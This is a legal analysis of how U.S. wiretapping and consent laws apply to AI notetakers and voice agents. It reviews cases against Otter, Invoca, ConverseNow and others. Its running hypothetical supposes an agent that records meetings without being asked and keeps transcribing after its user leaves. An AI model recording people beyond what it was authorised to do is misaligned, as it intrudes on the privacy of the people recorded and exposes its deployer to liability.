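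Electronic-transactions law already holds people to deals that their programs make, so someone who deploys a purchasing agent can't escape an order just because nobody reviewed it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract remains valid even if an "electronic agent" formed it without human review, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie notes that this condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

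The deployer doesn't necessarily also intend every recording the agent makes. Contract law enforces what a party appeared to agree to because the other side relied on that appearance, so a seller can be bound by an offer he meant as a joke. The client in a secretly recorded meeting hasn't relied on any appearance of consent, and criminal law ordinarily requires a guilty mind. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) doesn't establish intent either. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong information about a discount, but the customer didn't need to prove that the airline had intended to mislead him.

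### The ban on secret listening devices

Section 2512 of the federal code is aimed at makers and sellers of bugging equipment. It forbids people to intentionally make, sell or possess a device if they know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The section is attractive to plaintiffs and prosecutors pursuing developers because they don't have to show that the developer intended any particular recording.

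Most agents fall outside the ban on devices "primarily useful" for secret eavesdropping. A meeting assistant that also books flights and drafts email isn't primarily useful for eavesdropping, and a notetaker that appears by name in the list of participants operates fairly openly. The ban could apply to an agent whose maker advertises that it joins calls invisibly or hides its name from the other participants. Whether software alone is a "device" is also disputed.

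A related case, *Luis v. Zang* (2016), shows how a software maker can become liable. A husband had installed the monitoring program WebWatcher on his wife's computer, and a man who had exchanged messages with her sued the company that made it. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed on allegations that the company had marketed WebWatcher for secret monitoring and that the program sent the captured messages to the company's servers. Those allegations would not apply to a developer that sells a general assistant and never receives the audio.

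### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, defendants in civil suits cannot assert as a defense that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text of *Civil Code section 1714.46* on Public.Law. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026 according to Baker Botts, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The bill's author was concerned about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, but the wording is general enough to cover a suit over an agent's recording.

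Under AB 316, defendants keep their other defenses and may present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The plaintiff must still prove her case, which under section 632 includes showing that the defendant recorded her intentionally. AB 316 applies only in civil actions, so it doesn't help prosecutors, and a state law can't change what a plaintiff must prove under the federal Wiretap Act.

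The difficult question is whether AB 316 lets a deployer argue, "I didn't intend to record anyone, because the agent started by itself." The plaintiff would call this the forbidden defense in different words. The deployer would answer that she is denying the required intent, not blaming the AI. Her reading seems better. Otherwise, AB 316 would turn an intentional offense into one that requires no fault, and a legislature that wanted that change would probably have said so. But AB 316 would still prevent her from arguing that the agent's independence relieves her of responsibility for a recording she knew about.

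AB 316 is more useful in a negligence suit, where the plaintiff has to prove a lack of ordinary care rather than intent. A developer might reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. However, people recorded by an agent would have to prove actual harm to win a negligence claim, and many recordings cause no harm that is easy to prove.

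### Two proposals from legal scholars

Legal scholars have proposed ways to deal with the missing intention, but not specifically for wiretapping. There appears to be no scholarly article from 2026 on interception by AI agents. Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied to Agentic AI*, written for practitioners, discusses CIPA. The nearest academic work deals with hacking, contracts and liability in general. Two earlier proposals are broad enough that they could be applied to a recording.

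In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one shouldn't lower a person's duty of care. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

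This approach would supply the intent that the employee analogy lacks. If an agent joins a call and transcribes it, a recording is the foreseeable consequence, so the law would presume that the agent intended to record. The deployer would then be responsible, as an employer would be for an employee. The developer would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as making the agent ask before it transcribes.

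Ayres and Balkin justify the change by arguing that the law normally considers what people actually intended partly to protect liberty, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid lawful and valuable activities. Software, they argue, has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear punishment. This reasoning works for the program, but a court would impose the penalty on a person. A deaf employee who relies on an agent for captions might stop using it if a transcript it unexpectedly saved could make her a criminal.

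Courts also can't easily adopt the proposal. The Wiretap Act requires that a person act "intentionally", and judges resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Congress or a state legislature would have to change the law. A reasonable version would apply only to civil suits and leave the criminal offense as it is. Ayres and Balkin applied their approach to defamation and copyright, where intent often affects liability or damages without making the defendant a criminal.

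**Agents that obey the law.** *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on the agents themselves. It argues that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could detect that someone was about to use it for murder. An agent could have such duties without having any rights. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would help their users.

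O'Keefe and colleagues disagree with Ayres and Balkin about mental states. They think courts could infer an agent's intentions from its instructions, its behavior and the reasoning it writes out as it works, although they warn that this reasoning may not accurately describe how the agent reached its decision. They also suggest that intention may often be unnecessary, because the conduct is what matters. On that view, an agent would comply with recording law if it never recorded a conversation without the consent the law requires, whatever its mental state.

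This proposal is the more attractive one for people on a call because it would prevent the recording. But an agent often can't tell which state's law applies, so it would usually have to ask everyone for permission before recording. The proposal is less useful once someone has been recorded illegally, because an agent has no money to pay damages. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and present their idea as an addition to human liability. They also make their main case for high-stakes uses such as government, which are very different from a consultant's meeting assistant.

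The two proposals are compatible. A legislature could require developers to build agents that ask before recording, and make the developer or deployer pay if an agent records without asking because somebody failed to take reasonable care.

### Ana, her vendor and the developer

The table applies each existing theory to Ana's calls, assuming that a separate vendor received the audio.

| Theory | Ana | The vendor | The developer |
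|---|---|---|---|
| Design or default | Weak, because she never chose to record | Strong, if it built its service to capture calls by default | Possible if it set the default, but it may not have acquired any audio |
| Knowledge | Strong for calls after she saw a transcript | Possible if it knew that the agent was recording people unasked | Weak if it knew only general error rates |
| Procurement | A prosecutor must show that she wanted the vendor to intercept, and most courts allow no private suit | Doesn't fit, because the vendor did the intercepting | Possible crime if it deliberately arranged for the vendor to intercept, but usually no private suit |
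| Employee analogy | The transcripts served her work, but the agent had no intention to attribute to her | Weak unless the agent was working for the vendor | Weak, because the agent was working for Ana |
| Secret-device ban | Doesn't fit an ordinary assistant | Doesn't fit a visible notetaker | Applies only if it designed the agent mainly for secret recording |

For the first call, then, a plaintiff would have a stronger case against the vendor than against Ana. Once she had read a transcript, the case against her would be stronger under California's test of substantial certainty. AB 316 would stop her from arguing in a California court that the agent acted autonomously and was to blame. She could still try to prove that she didn't know about the transcripts, and the agent's activity log might show whether it had notified her.

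## Whether the agent is a party, a tool or an outside listener

If one of Ana's clients sues the vendor over the first call, the vendor can argue that it only supplied the recorder and that Ana had every right to be on the call. Under the party exception, a participant in a conversation cannot unlawfully intercept it. The vendor can rely on Ana's exception if a court treats the agent as her tool, like a tape recorder, but not if the court decides that the vendor used the agent to listen in as an outsider.

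### The party exception

California's version of the exception goes back to *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975). The defendant had recorded his own telephone conversation and later played the tape to other people. The Court of Appeal held that he had not violated section 631, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation."

On June 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied *Rogers* to a website in *Thomas v. Papa John's*. Papa John's used session replay, software that records a visitor's typing, clicks and scrolling so the site's owner can replay the visit. A visitor accused Papa John's itself of eavesdropping. The court ruled that a party "cannot be liable under section 631 for 'eavesdropping' on its own conversation". The trial judge had compared the company to a person who tapes a phone call, according to Crowell & Moring's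 *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*.

The decision is not binding precedent, and it protects only the participant. Two days later, the same court revived a section 631 claim against the department store Bloomingdale's, according to Mayer Brown's *The Ninth Circuit Briefly Speaks on CIPA Section 631* (2025). A business listening to its own calls isn't eavesdropping under section 631, but the section's clause on aiding and employing others may make it liable for bringing in a vendor, if the vendor counts as an outsider.

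Being a party to a call is no defense under section 632, so the brokerage in *Kearney* could break California law by taping calls that its own employees were on.

Under the Wiretap Act's one-party rule, a participant's consent can protect even a vendor that is plainly an outsider. Whether the vendor is a tool or an outsider therefore matters mostly under section 631, though it also matters under federal law when nobody on the call agreed to the recording.

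### Where the two tests come from

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained how California's federal judges came to disagree.

**The extension test** comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom's website used FullStory's session replay software, which captured visitors' activity, stored it on FullStory's servers and let Noom analyze it. The judge held that FullStory was an extension of Noom, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because nobody had alleged that FullStory itself used the data.

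**The capability test** comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which concerned similar software. The judge held that a vendor is an outsider if it can use the recording for another purpose, whether or not it does.

The best argument for the extension test is that the law shouldn't treat renting a recorder more harshly than owning one. If Ana may record her own call on a machine on her desk without violating section 631, it is hard to see why using a machine in someone else's data center should be a violation, as long as nobody there uses the recording. Most business phone systems and chat boxes run on other companies' computers, and a company that stores data can nearly always find some use for it. The capability test could therefore make ordinary hosting a crime, even though doubts about a criminal statute's meaning should favor the defendant.

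The judge in *Javier* relied on the wording of section 631 and on *Ribas* in judging the vendor by what it could do with a conversation. Section 631 has separate clauses on reading a message and on using what was learned. If a vendor becomes an outsider only by using the conversation, the reading clause depends on use as well, and the use clause adds little. In *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court was concerned that the husband had an "unannounced second auditor" on the line. It didn't ask why Joan Clark had listened on the extension or what she planned to do with what she heard. Another reason to judge the vendor by what it could do is that a speaker can't know what the vendor will decide to do with a recording next year.

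The argument from wording is weaker than it looks, because under the extension test the clause about use would still apply to an obvious outsider like Clark who uses what she overhears. *Ribas* is better support for the capability test, but judges have not set the limit that the test needs. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a federal judge in Washington relied partly on the lack of evidence that Amazon's call software was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose", which hardly any vendor could prove about its own software.

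Judges who adopt the capability test sometimes reject allegations that lack detail. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the judge adopted the test in 2023 but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Salesforce could use their chats for any other purpose. The judge let the case proceed in 2024, after the plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce trained its AI models on customers' chats. Those details would have satisfied the extension test too. A third group of judges asks only whether the vendor is a separate company, which would make every outside vendor an eavesdropper. Illston found that approach less helpful.

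Each test settles only whether the vendor is an outsider. The plaintiff must still prove that the vendor intentionally read the message in transit. The shopper in *Gutierrez* lost because she couldn't prove the vendor had read her message.

### Software that listens to customer service calls

The first prominent AI case was *Ambriz v. Google*, decided on February 10, 2025. The plaintiffs had called Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot. They spoke to a "virtual agent" and to human staff without knowing that Google was transcribing the calls, according to Frost Brown Todd's *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*. Google argued that it only sold a software tool to its business customers, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warned AI vendors that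 the mere ability to use callers' words may be enough for such a case to survive a motion to dismiss.

Invoca, which sells "conversation intelligence" software, lost the argument that it was not a third party to calls three times in 2025. In *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare*, a judge in the Eastern District of California held that Invoca's software listened to calls and produced data that Invoca could use to improve its product. The caller also sued VITAS for aiding Invoca, according to the order on Justia. In *Busby v. Invoca, Inc* (2025), a judge in the Northern District held that the plaintiffs had plausibly described a "third party wiretapper".

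The November 2025 ruling in *Valencia v. Invoca* concerned recorded calls with AT&T customers. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes Invoca's software as feeding the calls into an AI system that returned searchable transcripts and reports to the client. It allegedly also spotted phrases and detected callers' moods. Judge Hernán Vera of the Central District adopted the capability test. He also accepted the allegation that Invoca actually used the calls for its own purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). Invoca would therefore probably have lost under the extension test as well.

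### The AI that answered Domino's telephone

In *Taylor*, the software talked to callers as well as listening to them. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery, and heard an automated voice thank her for calling. She alleged that ConverseNow had redirected the call to its own servers, where an AI assistant introduces itself by name as an employee of the store. ConverseNow handles millions of conversations a month for more than a thousand stores. Its staff sometimes listen in to finish a complicated order and to help train the system.

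Illston adopted the capability test in August 2025 and held that Taylor had alleged enough to meet it. ConverseNow's website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products and advertisements, which goes well beyond what a tape recorder does. She distinguished the cases ConverseNow cited because the vendors in them had allegedly used the data only to serve their clients.

Illston also treated the vendor's status and its intent as separate questions. Taylor had to show that ConverseNow intended to intercept her call, but not that it intended to use her order for itself. Illston readily inferred the intent to intercept, since ConverseNow had tailored its software to Domino's telephone system and could hardly have recorded the call by accident. Intent would be much harder to show if an agent transcribed a meeting when neither its vendor nor its deployer expected it to, even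 if the vendor were plainly an outsider.

On the section 632 claim, ConverseNow argued that there is "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston rejected this argument too, because Taylor had also shared her card details, which was enough to allege a confidential conversation.

### The ruling on Otter.ai

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, which combines four lawsuits from 2025, concerns software much more like Ana's. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Otter's notetaker joins meetings by itself, transcribes them, takes screenshots and makes voiceprints that identify speakers in later meetings. They also allege that Otter trains its AI on the results. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account, and another participant's notetaker recorded him.

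Otter argued that it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or the meeting's host, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. In August 2026, Judge Lee nevertheless let the plaintiffs proceed on the theory that Otter was an outside eavesdropper, because they alleged that it had kept conversations and used them to develop its own models and services. That allegation of actual use meets both tests.

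The most detailed account of the individual claims is by O’Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

| Claim against Otter | Outcome in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues |
| CIPA, the core wiretapping claim | Continues for every California plaintiff |
| Illinois biometric privacy law, over voiceprints | Continues |
| Federal and state computer-access laws | Fails, because the plaintiffs alleged no loss of the kind these laws require |
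| Invasion of privacy | Continues only for the plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

Lee allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, according to MLex, so some of the failed claims may return.

According to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), the plaintiffs described their calls too vaguely for Lee, who required factual detail about the substance of a conversation before she would treat it as confidential. Calling it "private" or "sensitive" was not enough. This requirement is hard to reconcile with *Flanagan*, where confidentiality depended on whether a speaker expected anyone to overhear or record, whatever the subject. It is also stricter than Judge White's approach in the Siri case, which did not require the plaintiffs to disclose the content of their conversations. A person whose words are in an agent's transcript can easily supply the detail,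 but doing so would reveal in a public lawsuit what they wanted to keep private.

Clifford Chance also overstates the ruling when it describes the court as holding that Otter "was a third-party eavesdropper". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Lee held only that these were plausible. The same is true of *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and the three Invoca rulings. None of these judges has determined what a vendor did with anyone's words. The vendors in the chat cases over Converse and Beyond Yoga did better once judges looked at evidence, and an AI vendor could still show that it never trained on a particular plaintiff's calls.

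### Why a similar case failed in Illinois

Megan Lisota called a dental clinic several times over two years. Heartland Dental, which handled administration for the clinic, had moved its clinics to a phone system from RingCentral. The system transcribed calls as they happened, summarized them and analyzed callers' tone of voice. Lisota sued both companies only under the Wiretap Act.

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed her suit under the Act's ordinary-course exception for communications providers. Some courts extend the exception to anything that serves a provider's legitimate business purposes, while others require a connection between the interception and the provider's ability to deliver its service. Judge Lindsay Jenkins held that RingCentral qualified even under the narrower reading.

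Lisota argued that a telephone system doesn't need AI to connect patients with dentists. Jenkins answered that RingCentral was selling something more, an "AI-powered business communications platform", and could not provide it without listening to and transcribing calls. Lisota also objected that RingCentral used patients' calls to refine its algorithms for other customers. Jenkins considered this at least "incidental" to the service, because improving a service is part of providing it. She distinguished earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had scanned messages to target advertising. Advertising is less closely connected to providing a service, because it only supplies money that could come from other sources.

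In February 2026, Lisota filed an amended complaint arguing that RingCentral's AI tools are optional extras and not part of its core service, according to lawsnap's *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?* This was a sensible reply to Jenkins, since a telephone service that customers can buy without transcription evidently works without it. Jenkins dismissed the case again on July 24. Lisota had argued that the companies' reading would leave the exception without any limit, but Jenkins replied that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists," as quoted by Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. The dismissal was final in her court because Lisota had already had a chance to amend, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

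The weakness of this reasoning is that a provider can widen its exemption by advertising more. A telephone company has little excuse for transcribing plain calls but a very good one if it sells them as "AI-powered", even though the caller hears no difference and knows nothing about either product.

The exception is also less useful for agents than the result suggests. Lisota accepted that RingCentral was a communications provider. A notetaker that joins a meeting on another company's platform doesn't carry the call, so its vendor would first have to show that it is a communications provider. It would then have to explain why a recording that nobody requested was part of its ordinary business, and Judge Freeman was skeptical of a similar argument about Google's false activations.

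The federal exception does not defeat a claim under CIPA either. In Illinois, training on calls was "incidental" to RingCentral's service, but in California the same practice made vendors look like eavesdroppers. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to favor states with a wiretapping statute like California's.

### When the agent itself takes part

Unlike a tape recorder, an agent may greet a caller, ask questions and agree to a delivery time. The company using it can then argue that it was taking part in the conversation.

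The federal exemption protects a "person" who is a party, so software can't be a party in its own right, at least for the purposes of that exemption. It is more useful to ask whom the software speaks for. The Ninth Circuit's hacking decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated a shopping assistant as its user's tool, which suggests that an agent usually speaks for the person who sent it. If Ana's agent asks a client to confirm a date, for example, the request counts as Ana's.

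ConverseNow argued in *Taylor* that it was a party to the calls because they went to its servers and the callers never reached Domino's. Judge Illston disagreed, writing that customers dial Domino's and think they are talking to Domino's, when ConverseNow has redirected them.

That answer might not be enough under federal law. As Jenkins noted in *Lisota*, federal courts define a party as "one who takes part in the conversation", even if the caller meant to speak to someone else. She traced the rule to *United States v. Pasha* (1964), which Congress had in mind when it wrote the exemption. ConverseNow looks like a party by that standard, since its assistant held the entire conversation with Taylor. Similarly, if Domino's had hired an outside answering service to take orders, few people would call the person who answered an eavesdropper.

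Illston's result is easier to defend if the assistant spoke for Domino's while ConverseNow kept a copy for itself. Domino's would then be the participant, and ConverseNow would be the second listener that the court warned about in *Ribas*. Illston's order doesn't make this distinction explicit, and another judge could reasonably rule the other way.

A California state court may consider this question in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in July 2026. The plaintiff alleges that she called a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent took the call. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports the allegation that such calls go to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting plays. The plaintiff heard that the call "will be recorded", but she complains that this did not tell her that another company would receive and use her words, according to *The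 Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026).

People who knowingly use a company's software have a weaker case. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Gen Digital, whose software received its users' browsing data. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had called themselves the company's users, making it hard to portray the company as an unannounced listener. They also couldn't explain how the software would work if the company received no data. An agent's account holder would face the same objections, but Brewer would not, having never signed up for Otter.

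The tape-recorder comparison is weakest when the agent itself decides to record. The recorder in *Rogers* was an extension of the man who used it because he had chosen to tape the call, and Otter likewise says that it acts at its customer's direction. If the agent starts transcribing without any direction, the vendor has to explain whose purpose it was serving. It could point to a standing setting or to a general instruction such as "manage my meetings". A clear enough setting would probably suffice, but with only a vague instruction, the vendor would be claiming to be the tool of a customer who never chose to record. That doesn't make the vendor an eavesdropper if it receives no audio, but it does weaken the extension test as a defense.

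### Training rights and other deployment choices

In most of the California rulings against AI vendors, the decisive allegation was that the vendor used customers' conversations to improve its own products. Plaintiffs often base this allegation on the vendor's own documents. Bleicher and Landis point out that the woman suing SoundHound quotes the company's privacy policy to show that it uses calls for its own purposes.

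A vendor that trains its models on the conversations it handles is an outsider under both California tests. A right to train that the vendor has never used matters only under the capability test. Training is an imperfect measure of how badly a vendor has intruded, because an employee who listens to a medical call to fix a client's problem may learn far more about the caller than training a model would reveal. It is still a reasonable dividing line if the concern is that a vendor hired to help one side of a conversation has begun using the conversation for its own benefit.

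The table shows how courts are likely to treat common arrangements, based on the reasoning in these cases. No court has ruled on most of these arrangements individually.

| Arrangement | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent processes everything on the user's device, and the vendor receives nothing | Tool | Tool |
| The vendor processes the audio, but its contract forbids any use of its own | Tool | Uncertain |
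| The vendor only stores recordings for the customer and deletes them quickly | Tool | Uncertain, but better than keeping them |
| The vendor trains on conversations unless the customer opts out | Outsider | Outsider |
| The vendor's staff review calls to improve its products | Outsider | Outsider |

Processing on the device is the safest choice because the vendor never acquires the conversation, but every step has to happen there. An agent that transcribes locally but sends the text to the vendor for a summary still gives the vendor the contents. The notetaker company Granola was sued even though it captured sound on the user's own computer.

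A contract that bars training should be enough under the extension test if the vendor complies with it. Under the capability test, the contract is enough if "able to use" means legally able. If it means technically able, as the reasoning in *Gladstone* suggests, the contract would help little, and the vendor would need a system that prevents its staff and models from reaching the data.

Retention limits leave the vendor with less data to use, but they have to be in place early and can't undo an interception that has already happened. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) warns that revoking Otter's access to a company's accounts does not delete what Otter has already captured.

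These precautions work only if the deployer knows which service her agent uses. An agent that can choose its own tools might send the audio to a transcription company whose terms she has never seen, and her contract with her usual vendor would not cover that company. Restricting the agent to approved services is therefore as important as the terms of those services. Section 632 would still apply even if the arrangement were perfect, because it covers recordings made entirely on the deployer's laptop.

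### Ana's vendor under both tests

Suppose Ana's vendor received the audio of all 30 calls. If it only produced transcripts for her, it is her tool under the extension test. The Californians' section 631 claims against it should then fail for the calls she attended, although they could object that she never told it to transcribe. If the vendor's terms let it train on her calls, it is probably an outsider under the capability test even if it has not yet done so. If it has trained on them, it is an outsider under both tests. Ana is a party to the calls she took part in, but she could be liable for employing an outside vendor if a client proved that she knew what the vendor was doing. Neither she nor a vendor acting as her tool can rely on her participation for the minutes after she hung up, because her agent was then recording other people's conversation and apparently said nothing that could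 count as taking part on her behalf. The ordinary-course exception is unlikely to protect the vendor from a federal claim over those minutes unless the vendor also ran the meeting service.

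## Whether the people recorded consented

A vendor that a court treats as an outside listener can still avoid federal liability if someone on the call gave "prior consent" to the recording, but in California and the other all-party states it needs consent from everyone on the call. When an agent starts recording without being asked, it may be unclear whether even its deployer consented.

### What a user agrees to by deploying an agent

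Before her first call, Ana agreed to let an agent manage her meetings. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a federal appeals court in Atlanta considered whether a similarly general permission covered a particular act of listening. Carmie Watkins sold Yellow Pages advertising by telephone and knew that her employer monitored sales calls. The company had told its staff that it would listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal. A supervisor then listened while Watkins and a friend discussed her interview for another job. The court held that Watkins had not consented to this by accepting the policy on sales calls or by knowing that the company was able to listen.

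By that reasoning, "take notes in my meetings" probably covers a transcript, while "manage my meetings" may cover only scheduling and reminders. The type of product also matters. Someone who installs an app sold as a notetaker should expect it to take notes. A general-purpose agent with access to a transcription tool is different, because under *Watkins* a user's knowledge that the agent could record does not by itself amount to consent.

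A human assistant could consent to a recording for Ana only with her authority, so whether the agent could consent for her also depends on what she had authorized. A vendor might argue that the agent consented for Ana when it switched on the transcription, but this is circular because the same act would be both the recording and the permission for it.

An agent might also accept someone else's recording. Suppose the meeting platform shows a notice that the host is recording, and Ana's agent clicks "Accept" before she joins. The host has asked for consent and can't see who clicked. But Ana never saw the notice, and consent usually depends on whether a person knew about the recording and went along with it. Under federal law, the host's own consent is enough. In California, the case could depend on whether the click counts as Ana's consent, and no court seems to have ruled on this.

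Consent must also come before the recording. If Ana reads the first transcript and likes it, her approval doesn't make that recording lawful, though it can count as consent for the next call.

The scope of Ana's consent matters more to the vendor than to her. If the recording counts as hers, she needs nobody else's permission under federal law because she took part in the conversation. If she didn't know about the recording, her defense is that she didn't intend it. A vendor that counts as an outsider has neither defense, because it wasn't part of the conversation and it built its service to capture speech. It would have to rely on the consent of a customer who never thought about recording.

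### When the consenting user leaves

Under federal law, consent has to come from "one of the parties to the communication". Once Ana hangs up, she is no longer a party to what the others say to each other. Her vendor could argue that the meeting was a single communication and that she agreed in advance to a recording of all of it. That seems wrong, because people accept the risk, recognized in *Ribas*, that a listener will repeat what they said, but they take no such risk with a person who has left. Ana would be in much the same position as a dinner guest who goes home and leaves a hidden tape recorder running.

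On that view, the rest of the recording is unlawful even in a one-party state unless at least one person still on the call had agreed to it. If Ana says "my assistant will stay and take notes" and a client answers "fine", then under federal law that client's consent covers the rest of the recording. If she says nothing, the vendor would have to find a participant who knew about the transcription and went along with it.

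The same gap exists when the agent joins before its user and transcribes the early arrivals' small talk, or when the user never joins, as happened at the Ontario hospital. Developers can close it fairly easily by making the agent stop recording whenever its user is not connected. An agent can detect that much more reliably than which state each participant is in.

### Training on the recording as a wrongful purpose

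One party's consent is not a defense if someone intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (statute quoted in Duane Morris' *Massachusetts Federal Court Dismisses Adtech ECPA Class Action*, 2026). This crime-tort exception covers, for example, recording a person in order to blackmail them. It has become important in lawsuits over AI notetakers because the account holder has usually agreed to the recording, and the plaintiffs need a way around that consent.

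Plaintiffs mainly argue that training AI on the conversation is the wrongful purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, the plaintiffs suing Otter allege that it committed the torts of intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs) and conversion (taking someone's property) by using people's words to train its speech recognition for profit. The complaint against Granola, another notetaker company, goes further. Bleicher and Landis report that it alleges Granola's violations of CIPA and other laws are themselves enough to defeat the user's consent.

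Barnes & Thornburg point out that the Ninth Circuit requires a purpose other than the interception itself, whereas the torts alleged against Granola amount to little more than the recording. The CIPA version of the argument has a further problem, because if breaking California's recording law were enough, nearly every secret recording of a confidential conversation in California would lose its federal protection. The federal one-party rule would then become an all-party rule there. Congress let states pass stricter laws, but it probably didn't mean to let each state change the federal law.

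The training argument is stronger because training is a separate, later act. It is weakest on whether training is a tort. It is far from clear that people own the words they speak in a meeting, and the claim is harder to prove if the company removes names before using the data.

Most of the case law concerns hospitals and other businesses that put tracking software on their websites. In *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*, the patient whose procurement theory failed also relied on the crime-tort exception, alleging that PeaceHealth meant to violate HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, by disclosing patients' information. Cahoy reports that the court required a wrongful act "separate and secondary to the acquisition of the information" and held that she had offered conclusions without supporting facts, but allowed her to amend her complaint. Fisher Phillips' *Multi-Court Split on Website Tracking Federal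 Wiretapping Claims Creates Compliance Confusion* (2026) adds that using the data for targeted advertising was not enough to show an unlawful purpose.

*Nichols* doesn't establish that a HIPAA violation can never count. Later the same month, a federal court in Illinois let a patient, Alana Hannant, rely on a HIPAA violation in her case against a hospital over its Google, Microsoft and Meta trackers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Health System Is Stuck With Website User Tracking Claim* (2026).

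Judges also disagree about whether the crime-tort exception applies to companies whose motive was money. In *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare* (2025), a Massachusetts federal court held that it doesn't apply to browsing data collected for "commercial purposes or advantages", according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act’s Crime-Tort Exception* (2025). In *Krzyzek v. OpenX* (January 2026), a judge in the Northern District of California refused to treat a profit motive as an automatic defense. Fisher Phillips report that tracking people to build profiles of them could be enough for the exception to apply. *Krzyzek* is more persuasive, because the exception depends on whether the planned use is a crime or a tort, and a use such as blackmail can be criminal even when the motive is profit.

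Judge Lee found the training theory plausible in the Otter case, according to O'Connell, but appeals courts may narrow it. In May 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the federal appeals court in Chicago to require that a party intend a separate crime or tort (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Stein v. Edwards Elmhurst Health Seventh Circuit*, 2026).

The exception applies only if the interception had a wrongful purpose, so it fits poorly when a deployer's agent recorded without being asked. Ana, for example, had no purpose in recording. A vendor whose terms provided for training from the start is easier to accuse of a wrongful purpose.

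### Notice and implied consent in all-party states

Consent can be express, as when someone says yes or clicks a button, or implied, as when someone knows about the recording and keeps talking. Someone who doesn't know about the recording can't give implied consent. Most businesses rely on implied consent, which callers give by staying on the line after hearing that the company is recording. In *Garner v. Amazon*, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington applied the same idea to a household member who knew about false wakes and kept using the smart speaker.

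The notice therefore has to reach each person early enough before the recording starts that they can object or leave. A sentence that most people never see may not be enough. In 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court revived a wiretap suit against the shoe retailer Clarks because it wasn't clear that visitors to its website had adequate notice of its data practices, according to Law360's *Pa. Panel Revives Clarks Website Visitor's Wiretap Suit*. People can also miss a line at the bottom of a calendar invitation, especially if they join from a forwarded link.

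How much the notice must contain is harder to settle. The woman suing SoundHound over her Chipotle order was told that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that SoundHound's voice agent also transcribed the call as she spoke, took down her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI. She also alleges that SoundHound shared call data with outside contractors. She says she agreed at most to the restaurant recording the call.

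Her argument is much stronger under section 631 of CIPA than under section 632, which covers only confidential conversations. Someone who has just heard that a call will be recorded can't easily claim she expected nobody to record it, regardless of who does the recording. Section 631 has no confidentiality requirement, so the court would have to decide whether consent to "recording" includes consent to SoundHound's involvement.

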